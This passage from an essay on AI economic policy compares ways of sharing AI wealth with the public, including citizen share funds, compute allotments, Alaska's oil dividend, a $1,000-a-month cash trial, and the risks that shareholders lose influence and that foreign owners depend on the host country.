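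Critics also object to who would hold the shares and to the risk of relying on them for income. The columnist Scott Stanford complained in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that all these plans leave the equity with the government. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump prefers equity to cash payouts. Putting the shares into people's own accounts, which Axios mentions as a possibility, would meet Stanford's objection but would also split up the shareholder votes. Futurism objected that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. If AI shares halved in value, Sanders's dividend would halve too, unless the fund based the dividend on an average over several years or also owned other kinds of business.

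### A personal share of compute

On a podcast in 2024, Altman suggested that everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba include access to compute among the lasting claims on economic growth that the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million programme might study.

People could buy the same compute with cash, so an allotment mainly protects them against rising prices. If the price of chip time doubles, $100 buys half as much, but someone with a right to 50 hours still has 50 hours and can sell them for twice as much. If the price collapses, so does the value of the allotment. A right to a fixed share of all compute would lose less value as capacity grew. But if the public's share were a fifth, giving each American $12,000 a year would require all compute to rent for a total of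 $20.4 trillion a year, nearly two-thirds of what the US economy produces today.

The legal form of an allotment of compute matters as much as its size. If the shopkeeper has credits with one company, she loses them if it closes her account. If she owns part of a machine in somebody else's building, she could sell her share or take the building's owner to court, but she would still need the building's electricity and network. People who were short of money would probably sell their allotments to firms. They would then have an ordinary cash income, and the firms would direct the compute.

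### Letting anyone in the world invest

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that private companies build advanced AI under their host government's rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. It compares this model with a national project and with international bodies that governments would run jointly. The model is appealing because it relies on company law and property rights, which already work, and gives foreigners a stake in another country's success.

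People who bought shares in AI companies would own ordinary property with voting rights. But founders can keep control through shares that carry extra votes, which would leave other shareholders with an income but little say. Buyers would also pay today's price, which already reflects the profits investors expect, so they would do unusually well only if the companies earned more than expected. Founders and early investors would gain the most, and people who think these companies have endangered everyone may find it hard to accept a scheme that makes their owners very rich.

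The scheme also doesn't help people with no savings. Altman said in 2022 that something like half of Americans owned no shares or land. People without savings would need a government to buy shares for them, with money from one of the other schemes.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has run the best-known dividend of this kind for more than forty years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident. The state had planned to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan treated newcomers unfairly.

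Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. This made little difference until oil revenue fell. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the dividend was ordinary spending that the legislature had to approve each year and the governor could veto.

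Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising a dividend of about $3,000. To help pay for it, he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending in 2019, including a large part of the state university's funding. Opponents started a campaign to remove him, and he restored some of the funding. The dividend that year was $1,606. It reached a record $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, but was back to $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, that was worth less than a third of the first payment.

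Even a payment that goes to every voter can be cut, as Alaska's dividend was. Alaskans punished the cut in elections, but they didn't get the old formula back, because the state had no income tax and the dividend competed with schools and roads for the same money. No governor has drawn on the principal, though. A national fund would protect people much better if the country's constitution covered the payment as well as the principal.

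To measure how the dividend affected work, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. The dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year was never enough to live on, so the study is little help in predicting how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on.

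### A thousand dollars a month for three years

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, tested a payment of the size in the calculation above. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Average household income was about $30,000, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent.

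In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 12 cents for each dollar they received. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no sign that the money helped people hold out for better jobs, which they had hoped it might do.

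Recipients also spent about $310 a month more than the control group. The largest increases were for food ($67), rent ($52) and transport ($50), and recipients gave more money to friends and relatives. Their savings and debts both rose, and their net worth hardly changed.

This is fairly reassuring for anyone who fears that people with a basic income would stop working, although a permanent payment might have a larger effect than one with a known end date. The trial provides little evidence about dependence, because the payments ended on schedule, recipients had no right to more, and most could still earn a wage.

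### Whether owners could keep what they own

Shares protect people only if people keep them and the shares remain a large part of the economy. Europe's landed aristocrats are a discouraging precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned most of the capital, which was mainly land, and dominated politics. Within two centuries industrialists had overtaken them, peacefully in many countries.

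People who lived on AI shares could lose ground in the same way. The best new investments were factories and railways, and their founders kept much of the profit. Today's small investors likewise can rarely buy into a start-up before it becomes valuable. Shareholders also know much less than managers about what a company is doing, and AI managers would make that gap wider. Suppose the existing owners lose a fraction *ℓ* of their share of all capital to newcomers each year. After *n* years, they have kept

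(1 − *ℓ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

of the share they started with. If *ℓ* is 1 percent, their share takes 69 years to halve. If it is 10 percent, it takes less than seven.

The owners could still be getting richer. If total wealth grows by 20 percent a year and their share of it shrinks by 10 percent, their wealth rises by 8 percent. But they lose influence, and might then be unable to protect their wealth.

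A recurring tax would slow the loss of influence. Altman's levy would take 2.5 percent of every large company every year, including companies that didn't exist when it began. With a 10 percent annual loss, the public's share would settle at about 20 percent, provided people kept their shares. The one-time tax in Sanders's bill would give the public 50 percent of the AI companies at first, but at the same rate of loss its share would fall to 17 percent after ten years and 6 percent after twenty.

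No tax helps if the people in power stop enforcing the law. Shares are entries in a register, and their owners also rely on courts and police to uphold them. The best reason to expect enforcement to continue is that powerful people need courts and police too. Today's pensioners couldn't defend their investments by force, but a government that seized them would frighten every other investor. The British aristocracy lost its dominance but kept some of its property, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London.

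However, governments have sometimes taken one group's property without threatening anyone else's. When the United States interned Japanese Americans in 1942, many of them lost farms and businesses, while their neighbours' property stayed as safe as before. Citizens' AI shares would therefore be safest if they were the same class of shares that founders and large investors own, because a special class held only by ordinary citizens would be much easier to cancel.

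### People outside the host countries

Most of these schemes would pay nothing to people outside the United States. Sanders justifies his fund by arguing that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but only Americans would get the dividend. If the same $350 billion a year went to everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42, which is three weeks' income for someone who lives on $2 a day. But Americans would get only about 4 percent of the money, so Congress seems unlikely to vote for it.

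Other countries could fund their own basic income or wage insurance by taxing the AI their residents use. If a country of 50 million people spent $2 billion a year on foreign AI, a 20 percent tax would raise $8 per person a year. The suppliers might leave if the rate went much higher, and their home government might retaliate. Many countries would also struggle to deliver the money because, according to Anthropic, only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection.

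Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share AI's benefits among its members through trade, common rules and help for developing countries. The coalition would deliberately disadvantage countries that stay outside it. He also wants members to coordinate their income support, but he doesn't propose that rich members pay poorer ones a regular income.

A national fund can own AI shares without hosting an AI company. According to Fortune (2026), countries including Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning AI-focused funds. Poor countries would find this much harder. To pay 50 million people $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return, a government would need $1.25 trillion. If the country produces $2,500 per person a year, that is ten years of its output. The need for so much capital also limits what Bostrom's model could do for such a country, even though its citizens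 would be free to buy shares.

Foreign owners also depend on the host government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had strong reasons, but a country that lived on AI dividends could face the same measure in any serious dispute with the host. An allotment of compute would be even easier to cut off, as foreign users of Fable 5 found in June. A government could reduce the risk by spreading its shares across several host countries, or by getting AI companies to build data centres on its own territory, where the companies would need its land and electricity.
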